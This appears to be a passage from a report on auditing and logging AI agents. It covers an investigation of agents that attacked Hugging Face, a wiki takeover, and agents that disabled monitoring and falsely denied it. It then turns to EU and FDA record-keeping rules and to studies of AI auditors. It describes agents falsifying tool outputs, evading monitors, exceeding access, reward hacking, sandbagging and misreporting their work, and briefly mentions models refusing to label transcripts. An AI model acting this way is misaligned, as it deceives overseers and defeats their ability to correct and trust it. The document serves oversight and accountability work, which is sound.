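OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They took no payment. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, supplied the data and could redact non-public information from their report. They could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could ask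 for more data and received much more over three visits.

| Visit | Transcripts available | How OpenAI chose them | Share of relevant activity covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Searches for signs of the intrusion | Not yet measured |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | As before | About 30% of messages on the attack |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300, including 1,196 from a new search | Any ExploitGym transcript from 7–13 July that mentioned the main message board | A little over 90% of activity on that board |

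The investigators also had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and used it to test whether the transcripts were complete. On the second visit they drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack. They could trace only three of the 15 to a transcript in their collection. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six. It then repeated the test on about 300 messages, which produced the 30% estimate.

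A search for signs of an intrusion is more likely to find the parts that the searchers already know about. On 3 August the investigators proposed a wider collection, but said they could proceed without it if their report described the limits. OpenAI first chose the smaller collection, which was quicker, then assembled the wider one after seeing how little the first covered.

With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them. They identified the likely agent but not the action for six others, and found nothing for the last one. This is much better evidence that the set was complete than a company's assurance, but it covers only agents that used the main board. With a list of every run in the test, the investigators could have drawn their own random sample, including agents that communicated elsewhere.

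### The cost of reading 1,300 transcripts

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, roughly $300 per transcript, to have models read them and do other analysis. Sanayei and colleagues spent about $3 per run on their much shorter records.

The main reader was GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. OpenAI had restricted access to the unreleased research model behind the other 95%, so the investigators could not rerun it to test their explanations.

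The published accounts differ on how many working Hugging Face credentials an agent found. Wijk and colleagues write that it found two on 10 July, while OpenAI counts 14 in its own technical report, published the same day as theirs. The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

### Reconstructing when things happened

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not recover them in the time available. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for instance from a web server's reply, and estimated the times in between. If entries a and b have known times t_a and t_b, the estimate for an entry k between them is:

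t_k = t_a + (t_b − t_a)(k − a)/(b − a)

For example, if entry 100 is from 12:00 and entry 140 is from 12:20, the formula puts entry 110 at 12:05 because it treats every step as equally long. If one command before entry 110 had run for 15 minutes, the true time would be about 12:16.

The investigators tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighbouring ones. Across about 139,000 cases, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. The test over-represents stretches with many known times, so errors may be larger elsewhere. OpenAI also retrieved 20 exact times for comparison, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

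Readers can follow the order of events within one transcript without timestamps, but they need timestamps to tell which of two agents acted first. Wijk and colleagues found at least three agents that seem to have falsified a tool output before the agent that made the practice widely known. They acknowledge that errors in their time estimates might explain this. A timestamp saved with each action would have shown which agent acted first.

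### False entries in 96 transcripts

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, about 7%, contain a falsified tool call. The investigators learned this only on their third visit. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, and they saw no sign that an agent had used falsified calls extensively to pass a task.

They found the 96 by having GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for tampering. In one, the recorded output does not match the command above it, and the agent expresses excitement in its reasoning that the falsification worked. In another, the agent ran a command that should have created a file, but no file appeared. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, although it was part of the same transcript. A log format that omits reasoning, such as Agent Flight Recorder, would have left out one of the best clues to the tampering.

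The true number is probably higher, because the search missed several cases that the investigators found by other means, including one by the agent that had started the message board. More careful falsification would also be harder to detect. At least a fifth of the agents expressed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, and earlier searches with looser criteria found that about half did.

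As in the Hearsay experiment, a hash chain would not have exposed entries that were false when written, but a separate record of the commands that actually ran could have. That record would have had to be kept where the agents could not access it, because some of them had gained control of software that ran their commands.

### Did the false entries reach graders or monitors?

OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that models tried to tamper with their records, but says that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Some critics have concluded that the 96 transcripts disprove this.

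The two reports conflict if OpenAI's graders and monitors read the same transcripts as the investigators, because those transcripts contain false outputs. Wijk and colleagues guess that a model looking for cheating would have read transcripts like theirs, but neither report establishes which files the graders and monitors used.

OpenAI's statement could also be true simply because no grader or monitor was reading these transcripts, which would leave the false entries nothing to deceive. The ExploitGym scorer did not check transcripts for cheating, so a false output in one could not have misled it. OpenAI's monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding work, and the company describes what its current system would have caught if it had been running during the attack.

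The two published reports don't contain enough information to determine whether the statement is true. OpenAI could settle the question by identifying the logs it means and comparing them with the 96 transcripts. If those logs contain the true outputs, the critics are wrong, and investigators should receive those logs next time.

### What the investigators could not establish

Even with the larger set, most transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. The test software sometimes reset an agent's working environment, which erased the latest part of its transcript and memory but not the messages it had posted on the board. After a reset, one agent saw messages of its own that it did not remember sending. If a user had asked that agent for a work report, it could have left out those messages without intending to deceive.

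The message board might also have changed before OpenAI copied it on 20 July, because agents had gained administrator access to the systems that ran it by 19 July. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages. They thought it unlikely that anyone had altered the board substantially, but had no transcripts from the days after 13 July to confirm this. A checkpoint of the board from 13 July, held on another system, would have shown whether the earlier messages had changed.

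The investigators could not rule out more extensive falsification or later edits to the transcripts. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed no sign of redaction. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

### Early warnings and the link to Hugging Face

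OpenAI had evidence of the message boards before the attack. On 27 June an alarm led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the internal server to communicate. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Heavy use by the agents made the server unavailable on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it and resumed testing on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board at that point.

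A decision record of the kind Brandes describes would have preserved what the on-call staff saw on 27 June, why they let the run continue, and which conditions had to remain true for that to be safe. The people who approved the restart could then have checked whether those conditions still held.

The replacement also left a gap in the evidence, because the investigators received only one transcript from before the switch. Wijk and colleagues report OpenAI's statement that switching to a new server erased the earlier messages, but OpenAI writes that it preserved the old server's storage, so the messages may survive.

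On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, which Hugging Face had disclosed four days earlier. OpenAI's staff had found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's server. Each company had kept records without knowing about the other's, and the matching details were strong evidence that both were investigating the same attack.

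### A wiki's edit history

The next case became known through records that OpenAI did not control. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective, an independent group, reported that AI agents had used a German programming wiki to exchange task answers and ways around restrictions. Volunteers had made about 20 edits to the wiki in the previous decade, but the researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by agents, as SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

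A moderator had deleted many of the wiki's pages, but the edit history remained. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues used it to rebuild the pages and published the result so that other people could examine the evidence. The software developer Simon Willison, for example, turned the published data into a searchable database.

According to the history, agents began posting on this wiki on 24 May, and the moderator started removing their posts on 2 June. In the week from 16 June, agents made about 13,000 edits. When they noticed the deletions, they created backup copies with names chosen to avoid deletion. The moderator had clearly noticed something in early June, although *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (The Next Web) reported that nobody noticed until late August.

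Visits from OpenAI's own network first appear on 21 June, and the editing stopped the next day. The timing suggests that someone at OpenAI had found the activity and ended it, but these records do not show who visited or why the editing stopped.

Linking the posts to OpenAI also took some inference. The agents used more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and 98.5% of the edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, but anyone can choose such a name or rent computers from that service. The evidence became much stronger on 5 September, when OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it had not disclosed this publicly. The company disputed the word "hacking" and said it had not reviewed the researchers' report before publication, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668*.

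OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, as a matter for research publications. It had handled the Hugging Face attack as a security incident and disclosed it promptly. Fortune (2026) reported that New York State Assembly member Alex Bores asked whether the wiki case proved the need for mandatory requirements. OpenAI said it would publish a framework for reporting misalignment.

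Wijk and colleagues published their report nine days before the wiki findings and could not have answered Bores's question in it, because their remit did not cover whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. They mention only that researchers at OpenAI had told them of improvised message boards since at least May. The transcripts they received could be nearly complete for the attack and still leave out the wiki.

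After the wiki findings, the Nightingale researchers searched the web for similar traces and found several more affected sites, according to a second Fortune (2026) report. Such a search can find only text that agents left in public and the site kept. It cannot recover an agent's instructions or reasoning, which only OpenAI's transcripts would contain. If every outgoing request had included an identifier for the agent's run, the moderator could have sent that identifier to OpenAI in June, and OpenAI could have found the matching transcript. An internal record of who first noticed the posts, when, and why they classed the posts as research would have made the delay easier to judge.

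### An agent's false denial

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It had been told earlier not to send messages during a search of the company's chat system, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts.

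In the second case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent was moving a program to a new setting and removed its connection to a monitor so that the program would match a reference version. The agent then told the user that it had not removed the monitor.

That denial is a claim in a work report, and a reviewer could check it simply by comparing the program before and after the agent's work to see whether the connection was still there. An audit trail should mark the denial "contradicted" and show what the user did between the denial and the check, because a user who believed the agent might have put the program into service without a monitor.

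In both cases, the agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards and interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken them. The record would not show why the second agent gave a false answer. The agent may have known its denial was false, or lost track of what it had changed. Its reasoning just before the denial would be the best evidence. OpenAI has suggested that the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence, but says it does not yet have a satisfying explanation.

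Removing a monitor causes the same problem as the broken customer log, because the alerts stop and an operator may assume that nothing is wrong. If each monitor had sent a regular heartbeat to a system that the agent could not change, by the same route as its alerts, the missing heartbeats would have exposed both the suppressed alerts and the missing connection.

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, warns that an agent may complete an action before the monitor identifies a concern. When the monitor stops an agent, OpenAI advises the customer to preserve the request and response identifiers, the tool calls and the application's own records, and to have the user compare the agent's actions with the work they intended. Customers can also have alerts sent to a system their own team runs, which gives them a copy outside OpenAI.

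## Record-keeping duties in the EU AI Act and in US drug regulation

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read only what OpenAI had kept and agreed to share. A law can limit some of a company's choices about what to keep and share. The EU's AI Act will require that certain AI systems be able to log their own operation and that companies keep those logs for at least six months, but developers will decide most of what the logs contain. An older US rule for drug makers applies to fewer companies but is stricter. Since 1997 it has required audit trails that keep the earlier entry readable after a correction, and the regulator expects staff to review those trails before a batch of medicine goes on sale.

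### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging rules cover only *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including recruitment, education, credit assessment and policing. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices. The agent that repaired a payment module in the 212-test example would probably fall outside both annexes, so the Act would not require anyone to log its work.

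The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it at work. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the wording on log storage that applies to providers, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives almost identical wording for deployers.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
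|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider, when designing the system | The system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | The same, for the automatic logs under its own control |

The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out three purposes, and the system must be able to record events relevant to each:

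- identifying situations in which the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- helping the provider monitor the system after it goes on the market
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

Article 12 does not specify which events or fields to log, except in one special case. appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, a guide for engineers, notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. A provider has to work that out from the system's purpose and risks.

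The EU AI Act sets specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. These systems must at least be able to record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

The duty to keep logs depends on who controls them. The provider will usually hold the logs if a recruiter's agent runs on the provider's servers, and the recruiter will if it runs on the recruiter's own computers. Some of the best evidence may be held by a third company, such as the supplier of the underlying model, and neither storage article covers logs that only this supplier controls. However, Article 25(4) requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The provider could use that agreement to get copies of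 the model traffic, which were the only records outside the operator's control in the Hearsay experiment.

### December 2027 and August 2028

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. It did not rewrite Articles 12, 19 or 26. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

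Many web pages, including some by companies that sell logging tools, still give the old date of 2 August 2026. Two examples are a developer's post, *EU AI Act Article 12 takes effect August 2* (2026), and IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, both based on the law as it stood before July. The confusion is likely to last because most of the Act's other rules did start to apply on 2 August 2026, which remains its general date of application according to the European Parliament's overview, *AI Act* (2025, updated this October).

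Many systems will be exempt from the logging duties even after the new dates. If a company puts a high-risk system into service before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. A recruitment agent launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without the logs required of newer systems. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agent whose developer keeps replacing its model may lose the exemption sooner, but the Act does not specify how large a change has to be.

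The amendment also removed machinery from the products to which the high-risk requirements apply directly. For the remaining products, the European Commission can limit several requirements, including Articles 12 and 19, where the product's own safety law gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits. Until then, makers of medical devices that contain AI cannot be certain which logging rules they will have to follow.

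### Six months of logs and five years of enforcement

Six months is the minimum retention period for logs. The period must also be "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a system whose mistakes take longer to surface needs a longer one. But the provider or deployer first decides what is appropriate, and by the time an authority disagrees, the logs may already be gone.

The difference matters most for the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing the Act. Under the amendment, it alone supervises most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. These would include a recruitment agent sold by the company that developed its language model. The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records and order a company to explain its system. It can fine a company up to five years after an infringement ends.

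Suppose such an agent wrongly rejects applicants on 10 January 2028, and its provider deletes the log, which is the main evidence, on 10 July. The AI Office could still act on the case until January 2033, four and a half years after the deletion.

The AI Office can also order a company to retain all the data and documents the Office considers necessary to assess compliance. Such an order could have helped the investigators of the wiki posts if the Office had issued it while the transcripts still existed. It can't restore a deleted log, so its value depends on how soon someone notices a problem.

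### What a compliant log can leave out

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic recording but does not specify which program must do it, or require a second program to keep its own log. A provider can therefore let the harness write the only log, as all sixteen frameworks in the Hearsay audit did.

The Act also does not require logs to be tamper-evident. An operator could keep its logs in an ordinary database that its own staff can edit, with no hash chain or outside checkpoint. Deleting a required log within six months would breach the storage duty, but without tamper evidence an authority might never find out. Article 15 covers cybersecurity, but it mainly deals with attacks by outsiders and does not address a company that rewrites its own records.

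Article 12 also leaves open whether providers must log the wording of an agent's reports. A provider could reasonably argue that a message such as "I have assessed every application" is relevant to monitoring, since a false one may hide a risk. Another provider could log only the tool calls, the errors and the final ranking of applicants, and treat the message as conversation.

The Act's logging requirements almost entirely omit verification status. The minimum fields for biometric identification come closest, because they include the identity of the people who verified a match. Article 14(5) generally requires two people to confirm such a match separately before anyone acts on it. But the only required detail about their check is who they were, so a log could hold both names without showing when they looked, what they looked at, or whether they agreed.

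One argument for leaving the log fields open is that Article 12 has to work for an exam-marking program, a medical scanner and an agent that sends email, and a fixed list would suit few of them. The drawback, as Zhao and colleagues point out, is that a firm can comply with the article and still be unable to prove a particular statement about its agent. The Act's drafters meant technical standards to supply the missing detail.

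### Two unfinished standards

In 2023, the European Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on the requirements for high-risk AI systems, including logging. They missed the April 2025 deadline and a later one that August. By October 2026, according to the European Parliament, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Companies don't have to follow these standards, but if a company follows one whose reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that it meets the requirement the standard covers.

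Two draft standards cover logging. The international draft, ISO/IEC 24970, describes in general how an AI system's logs can work. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework*, builds on it and ties logging to Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that prEN 18229-1 had gone out for comment, and stressed that neither was finished. CEN's page for prEN 18229-1 gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date, which would leave providers about six months before the Annex III duties begin.

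The draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), covers much of what an audit trail of reports needs. A log can contain generated text, decisions, and notes that a person adds later. An entry can include a time and a *source identifier*, which shows whether a component, a user or an outside observer produced it. A log could therefore record a colleague's check alongside the agent's claim, under the colleague's name. The draft also lists "user request outcome" among the events that can trigger logging, and an agent's closing report could count as one.

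The draft uses the word "can" for most of these, describing them as possibilities. It does require logging to make connections between entries traceable where this is technically feasible and necessary to manage risk, so a provider could leave a correction unlinked if its risk assessment did not call for the link. The provider's documentation must also justify the accuracy of any timestamps and describe what happens when logging fails, for instance when the log's memory is full. Such a rule would have been useful to OpenAI's customers during the months when part of their audit log was missing.

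CEN defines *traceability* under Article 12 more precisely than the Act does. Under its definition, an authority or the provider should be able to use the logs to reconstruct how the system was functioning and to verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. These checks concern the system's conduct, so an agent could pass both and still tell its user that it had read files it never opened.

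The European draft also uses *integrity* to mean both accuracy and completeness, so a hash chain alone would fall well short of its definition. Its definition of *event* is more helpful because it includes an expected change that does not occur. A provider could therefore treat a missing heartbeat, or a test that never ran, as an event to log.

For hazards that could cause irreversible harm, the European draft would extend storage until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. This could be much longer than the Act's six-month minimum, and would narrow the gap between that minimum and the AI Office's five years, at least for providers who choose to follow the standard.

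### What 21 CFR Part 11 requires

Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations (21 CFR Part 11) took effect in August 1997. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote it so that companies could replace paper records and handwritten signatures with electronic ones. Other FDA rules determine which records a company must keep. For example, a drug maker must keep complete data from the laboratory tests of each batch, and Part 11 sets conditions for keeping that data on a computer.

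Section 11.10(e) requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail that independently records when operators create, modify or delete electronic records. Changes to a record must not obscure earlier information. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record it belongs to, and FDA inspectors must be able to read and copy it.

The rule in 11.10(e) carries over a practice from paper notebooks. A chemist who corrects a figure draws a line through it, so that the old figure stays legible, and adds initials and a date. In the terms used for agents' claims, the rule requires a superseded entry to stay in the record.

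Section 11.50 of Part 11 also requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's name, the date and time of signing, and what the signature means, such as authorship, review or approval. The manufacturing rules require a second person to review the original laboratory records for accuracy, completeness and compliance, and to sign that they have done so. Readers can therefore see when a result has not been reviewed. The AI Act has no general requirement of this kind.

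The US rule does not require a hash chain or a copy held outside the company, and an administrator of the laboratory's software may be able to switch the audit trail off. FDA therefore recommends assigning the administrator role to people who are not responsible for the content of the records. In 2003 guidance, the agency said it would use discretion in enforcing several parts of Part 11, including the audit trail requirement, while it reconsidered the rule. It continued to enforce the underlying manufacturing rules, so inspectors who find a missing or disabled audit trail often cite the company for incomplete laboratory data or weak control of its computers.

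### Who reads the trail, and when

In its 2018 guidance on manufacturing records, *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP*, FDA says that the people who already have to review a record should review the audit trail of changes to it at the same time. FDA compares this to looking at the crossed-out entries on a paper record.

Where the rules require staff to review a record after each significant manufacturing step, or before a batch goes on sale, they should review its audit trail at the same time. Where the rules set no frequency, the company should choose one according to the risk. The guidance does not bind companies, but it shows them what an inspector is likely to ask.

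This ties the review to a decision. Under the same practice, the programmer in the 212-test example would have had to look at the entries behind the 14:03 message, including the 13:52 edit, before she merged the code.

In 2005, FDA inspectors found that analysts and supervisors at Able Laboratories, a generic drug maker in New Jersey, had replaced failing test results with passing ones. They had changed sample weights and the settings used to process the results, among other things. The laboratory's software kept audit trails, but the company's quality unit had not reviewed them when it approved batches for sale. Able recalled all its products and filed for bankruptcy that year.

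Much of the evidence at Able existed in a system the company owned, but the people responsible for approving the batches did not look at it. Their failure to look was a bigger problem than any missing log, and a stricter log format would not have fixed it.

### Annexes 11 and 22 in Europe

Annex 11, last revised in 2011, contains the rules for computerised systems in the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP). The 2011 version is less strict than Part 11 about whether to have an audit trail, since it asks companies to consider one on the basis of a risk assessment. It is stricter in saying that companies should document the reason for any change to relevant data and review their audit trails regularly.

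In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft revision of Annex 11 and a new draft Annex 22 on AI for consultation. The revised Annex 11 would make audit trails a firm expectation wherever users can create, change or delete manufacturing data. The trail would show who changed what, when and why.

The draft of Annex 22 would allow only AI models that no longer learn once in use and always give the same output for the same input in critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data reliability. Under the draft, generative AI and large language models should not be used in these applications. A company could use them for less critical work if qualified staff took responsibility for checking that the output was suitable.

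Under that draft, an agent built on a language model could help a chemist find documents, but the company could not rely on the agent's report to release a batch. Keeping agents' claims out of the release decision avoids much of the problem of auditing them. Final texts can differ from consultation drafts, so a manufacturer has to check the version in force before basing plans on either annex.

### One corrected report under both rules

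Suppose an agent has to review 60 files. At 14:03 it reports "I checked all 60 files and found no problems". At 14:40 it corrects itself and reports that it had skipped nine files, one of which has a problem.

One company uses the agent in a high-risk recruitment system launched in the EU after 2 December 2027, and the files are job applications. The other company is a US drug maker. Its files are laboratory results for one batch of tablets, and the agent's report is part of the batch's electronic records.

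| Item | AI Act, recruitment agent | Part 11 and manufacturing rules, laboratory agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the 14:03 report | Kept only if the provider chose to log such messages | Kept, and still readable after the correction |
| The 14:40 correction | The same | Kept, with its date and time |
| Link between the two | Not required | The trail shows the sequence of changes to the record |
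| The nine skipped files | Depends on whether the provider logs which files the agent opens | No entry required for reading a file |
| Whether anyone checked the report | Not required | A second person signs the review of the laboratory records |
| Minimum storage | Six months | One year after the batch's expiry date |

The storage periods can differ by years. If the tablets have a shelf life of two years, the drug maker has to keep its records for about three years, compared with the AI Act's minimum of six months.

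A well-designed log under the AI Act would have one advantage over the drug maker's audit trail, because it could show which files the agent opened. Section 11.10(e) covers actions that create, modify or delete records, but not opening a file, so the drug maker could keep a flawless audit trail and still be unable to show that the agent had read only 51 of the 60 files. A recruitment provider that logged every file the agent opened could show this and compare the number with the 14:03 claim.

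Part 11 also predates AI agents, and it does not define "operator". If the agent works under a chemist's login, the trail will attribute its entries to the chemist. The email example had a similar problem, because nothing at the gateway showed whether the agent or a person had sent the fourth message. The laboratory would need to give the agent its own account. It should also not let the agent sign records, because Part 11 treats an electronic signature as equivalent to one person's handwritten signature.

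In the third and most common situation, the 60 files are ordinary program code, so neither rule applies and the company can overwrite the 14:03 report as soon as the correction arrives.

### Keeping the record and limiting personal data

The recruitment log is likely to contain names, work histories and perhaps remarks about health. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary. Someone investigating an agent a year later would want the company to have collected more data and kept it longer.

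Data protection law, including the GDPR, still applies to personal data processed under the AI Act, as the amended Article 2(7) confirms. Both storage articles allow that law to set a different period from six months. A duty to keep a log can be a lawful reason to keep the personal data in it and to refuse an applicant's request to delete that data. But Article 12 does not prescribe the log's content, so a company that copies every application into its log in full may struggle to argue that the Act required this.

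The company can reduce the conflict by storing the two kinds of information separately. The log would hold a number for each application, the times at which the agent opened it, the agent's claims, and the result of any check. The applications themselves would be kept in another system for a shorter time. After the company deleted them, a reviewer could still tell from the log that the agent had claimed to check 60 applications but had opened only 51. The reviewer could no longer judge whether the agent was right to find no problem in those 51.

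Replacing personal data with fingerprints gives limited protection, because anyone can compute the fingerprints of likely values and see which one matches. This takes only two attempts for a field that contains "yes" or "no", and it also works on names, given a list of likely candidates. Adding a secret random value to each field before computing its fingerprint prevents this guessing, and the company can later destroy the secret. Until then, an auditor who needs to match a fingerprint with a surviving document must have access to the secret.

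The draft standards acknowledge the tension between logging and privacy but do not resolve it. The ISO/IEC draft lists data minimisation and removing identifying details among the ways to manage logs, and requires the provider to explain any limits that privacy places on logging. The European draft calls for longer storage where harm is irreversible, which conflicts with short deletion periods. If logs are deleted early, they may be gone by the time a rejected applicant suspects discrimination.

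Reviewers' names are also personal data. A "checked by" field records what an employee did and when, and over several months it could show how quickly each person works. An employer might use it in performance reviews, and staff who expected that might sign off checks faster. The company can limit this risk by restricting who may read the field and for what purpose. Removing the names would conflict with the drug rule, which requires a signature to identify the person responsible for the review.

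Article 4a of the amended AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as a person's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the storage period ends, whichever comes first. Their records of processing must state why they needed the data and why other data would not have been enough. A later reviewer can therefore read the reasons for using the data after the data have been deleted.

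## Reading the records at scale

Able Laboratories kept audit trails, but its quality unit did not review them before approving batches for sale. A company that runs thousands of agents may not have enough people to read the agents' records. Wijk and colleagues used AI models for most of the reading in their Hugging Face investigation. They warned that the main model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

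### How well models detect cheating in logs

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) quote that warning and test how far people can trust such readers. They used MALT, a collection of agent transcripts that METR (2025) built to test its own monitoring models. The transcripts come from two suites of agent tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and human reviewers labelled the misbehaviour in them. MALT also includes many runs that reviewers confirmed as harmless, so researchers can count false alarms.

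Hall and Thompson gave the logs to GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, which METR had already tested, and to the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They kept METR's prompt almost unchanged so they could compare the results. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the logs. If a model refuses to label a transcript, the operator should leave the transcript's claims "unchecked", because a missing flag could look like a clean result.

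With the false-alarm rate set at 5% of harmless runs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the *reward hacking* (gaming a task's score instead of doing the task) and around 80% of the *sandbagging* (an agent hiding what it can do). OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, puts GPT-5's detection rate for reward hacking at about 98%. The sandbagging result may not hold in real cases, because researchers typically produced the sandbagging transcripts by telling a model to sabotage a task and then editing the instruction out of its reasoning.

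In one of the easy cases, OpenAI's o3 had to build a system for a programming contest problem. It noticed that it shared a software library with the grader and rewrote the scoring function so that every submission would pass. It described the trick openly in its reasoning, and every auditor flagged the run.

Other transcripts contain much less evidence. In *BenchShield* (2026), a model received the task, the transcript and the result, but no records from the computers that ran the test. It missed 65% of the reward hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the other runs, which is worse than guessing. A transcript shows what the agent attempted, but a reader may need the grader's code to see whether the attempt could affect the score, and the outcome record to see whether it did. BenchShield's own detector, which uses evidence from the infrastructure, reached 96% accuracy, according to *Hacking or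 Just Failing?* (2026). The MALT and BenchShield tests used different runs, so missing records may explain only part of the gap between their results.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 100 of a company's 10,000 runs are bad, and its AI auditor catches 98% of bad runs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The auditor flags 98 bad runs and 495 good ones, so 83% of its 593 flags are wrong.

In general, if π is the share of runs that are bad, s the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of flags that are wrong is:

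(1 − π)f / [πs + (1 − π)f]

The table keeps s at 98% and f at 5% and changes only how common bad runs are.

| Bad runs | Correct flags per 10,000 runs | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 500 | 98% |
| 1 in 100 | 98 | 495 | 83% |
| 1 in 50 | 196 | 490 | 71% |
| 1 in 5 | 1,960 | 400 | 17% |

The 1-in-50 row is close to a measured rate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of them and of evading monitoring in 2%, though the two groups may overlap. The claims FaithDetector checked had the same base rate as the last row, which helps explain why so few of its flags were wrong.

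OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With the error rates in the example, that ratio would mean that about 3.3% of runs are bad. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. As agents improve, there are fewer bad runs to catch, so an auditor with the same accuracy would produce a larger share of false flags.

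When bad runs are rare, most flags will be wrong unless the false-alarm rate is very low. *RH-Detect* (2026) compared six models as detectors of reward hacking. A Gemini model wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless runs, a Qwen model 3.5% and GPT-5 Nano 35.3%. If 1 run in 100 were bad and the monitor caught 98% of the bad runs, a 2.2% false-alarm rate would make 69% of its flags wrong. The rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the flags to be right. Some false alarms come from agents that tried honestly and failed, and *Hacking or Just Failing?* finds that a more capable monitor better distinguishes failure from cheating.

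Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. An estimate can tolerate false alarms because a standard correction subtracts them. If q is the share of runs flagged, then:

π = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the example, q is 5.93%, and the formula returns the true 1%. But if the company assumes a false-alarm rate of 4% when the real one is 5%, the estimate doubles to about 2%. A false-alarm rate measured on METR's tasks may be off by more than one percentage point for a bank's agents, so the bank needs people to label some of its own runs.

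### Agents that adapt to audits

These calculations assume that agents behave the same way no matter how often anyone audits them. In the economics working paper *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) drop that assumption. The agent in their model chooses between an authorised action and a violation. If it commits a violation, it also decides how much to conceal, for instance by rewriting its command history or working through a part of the system with fewer logs.

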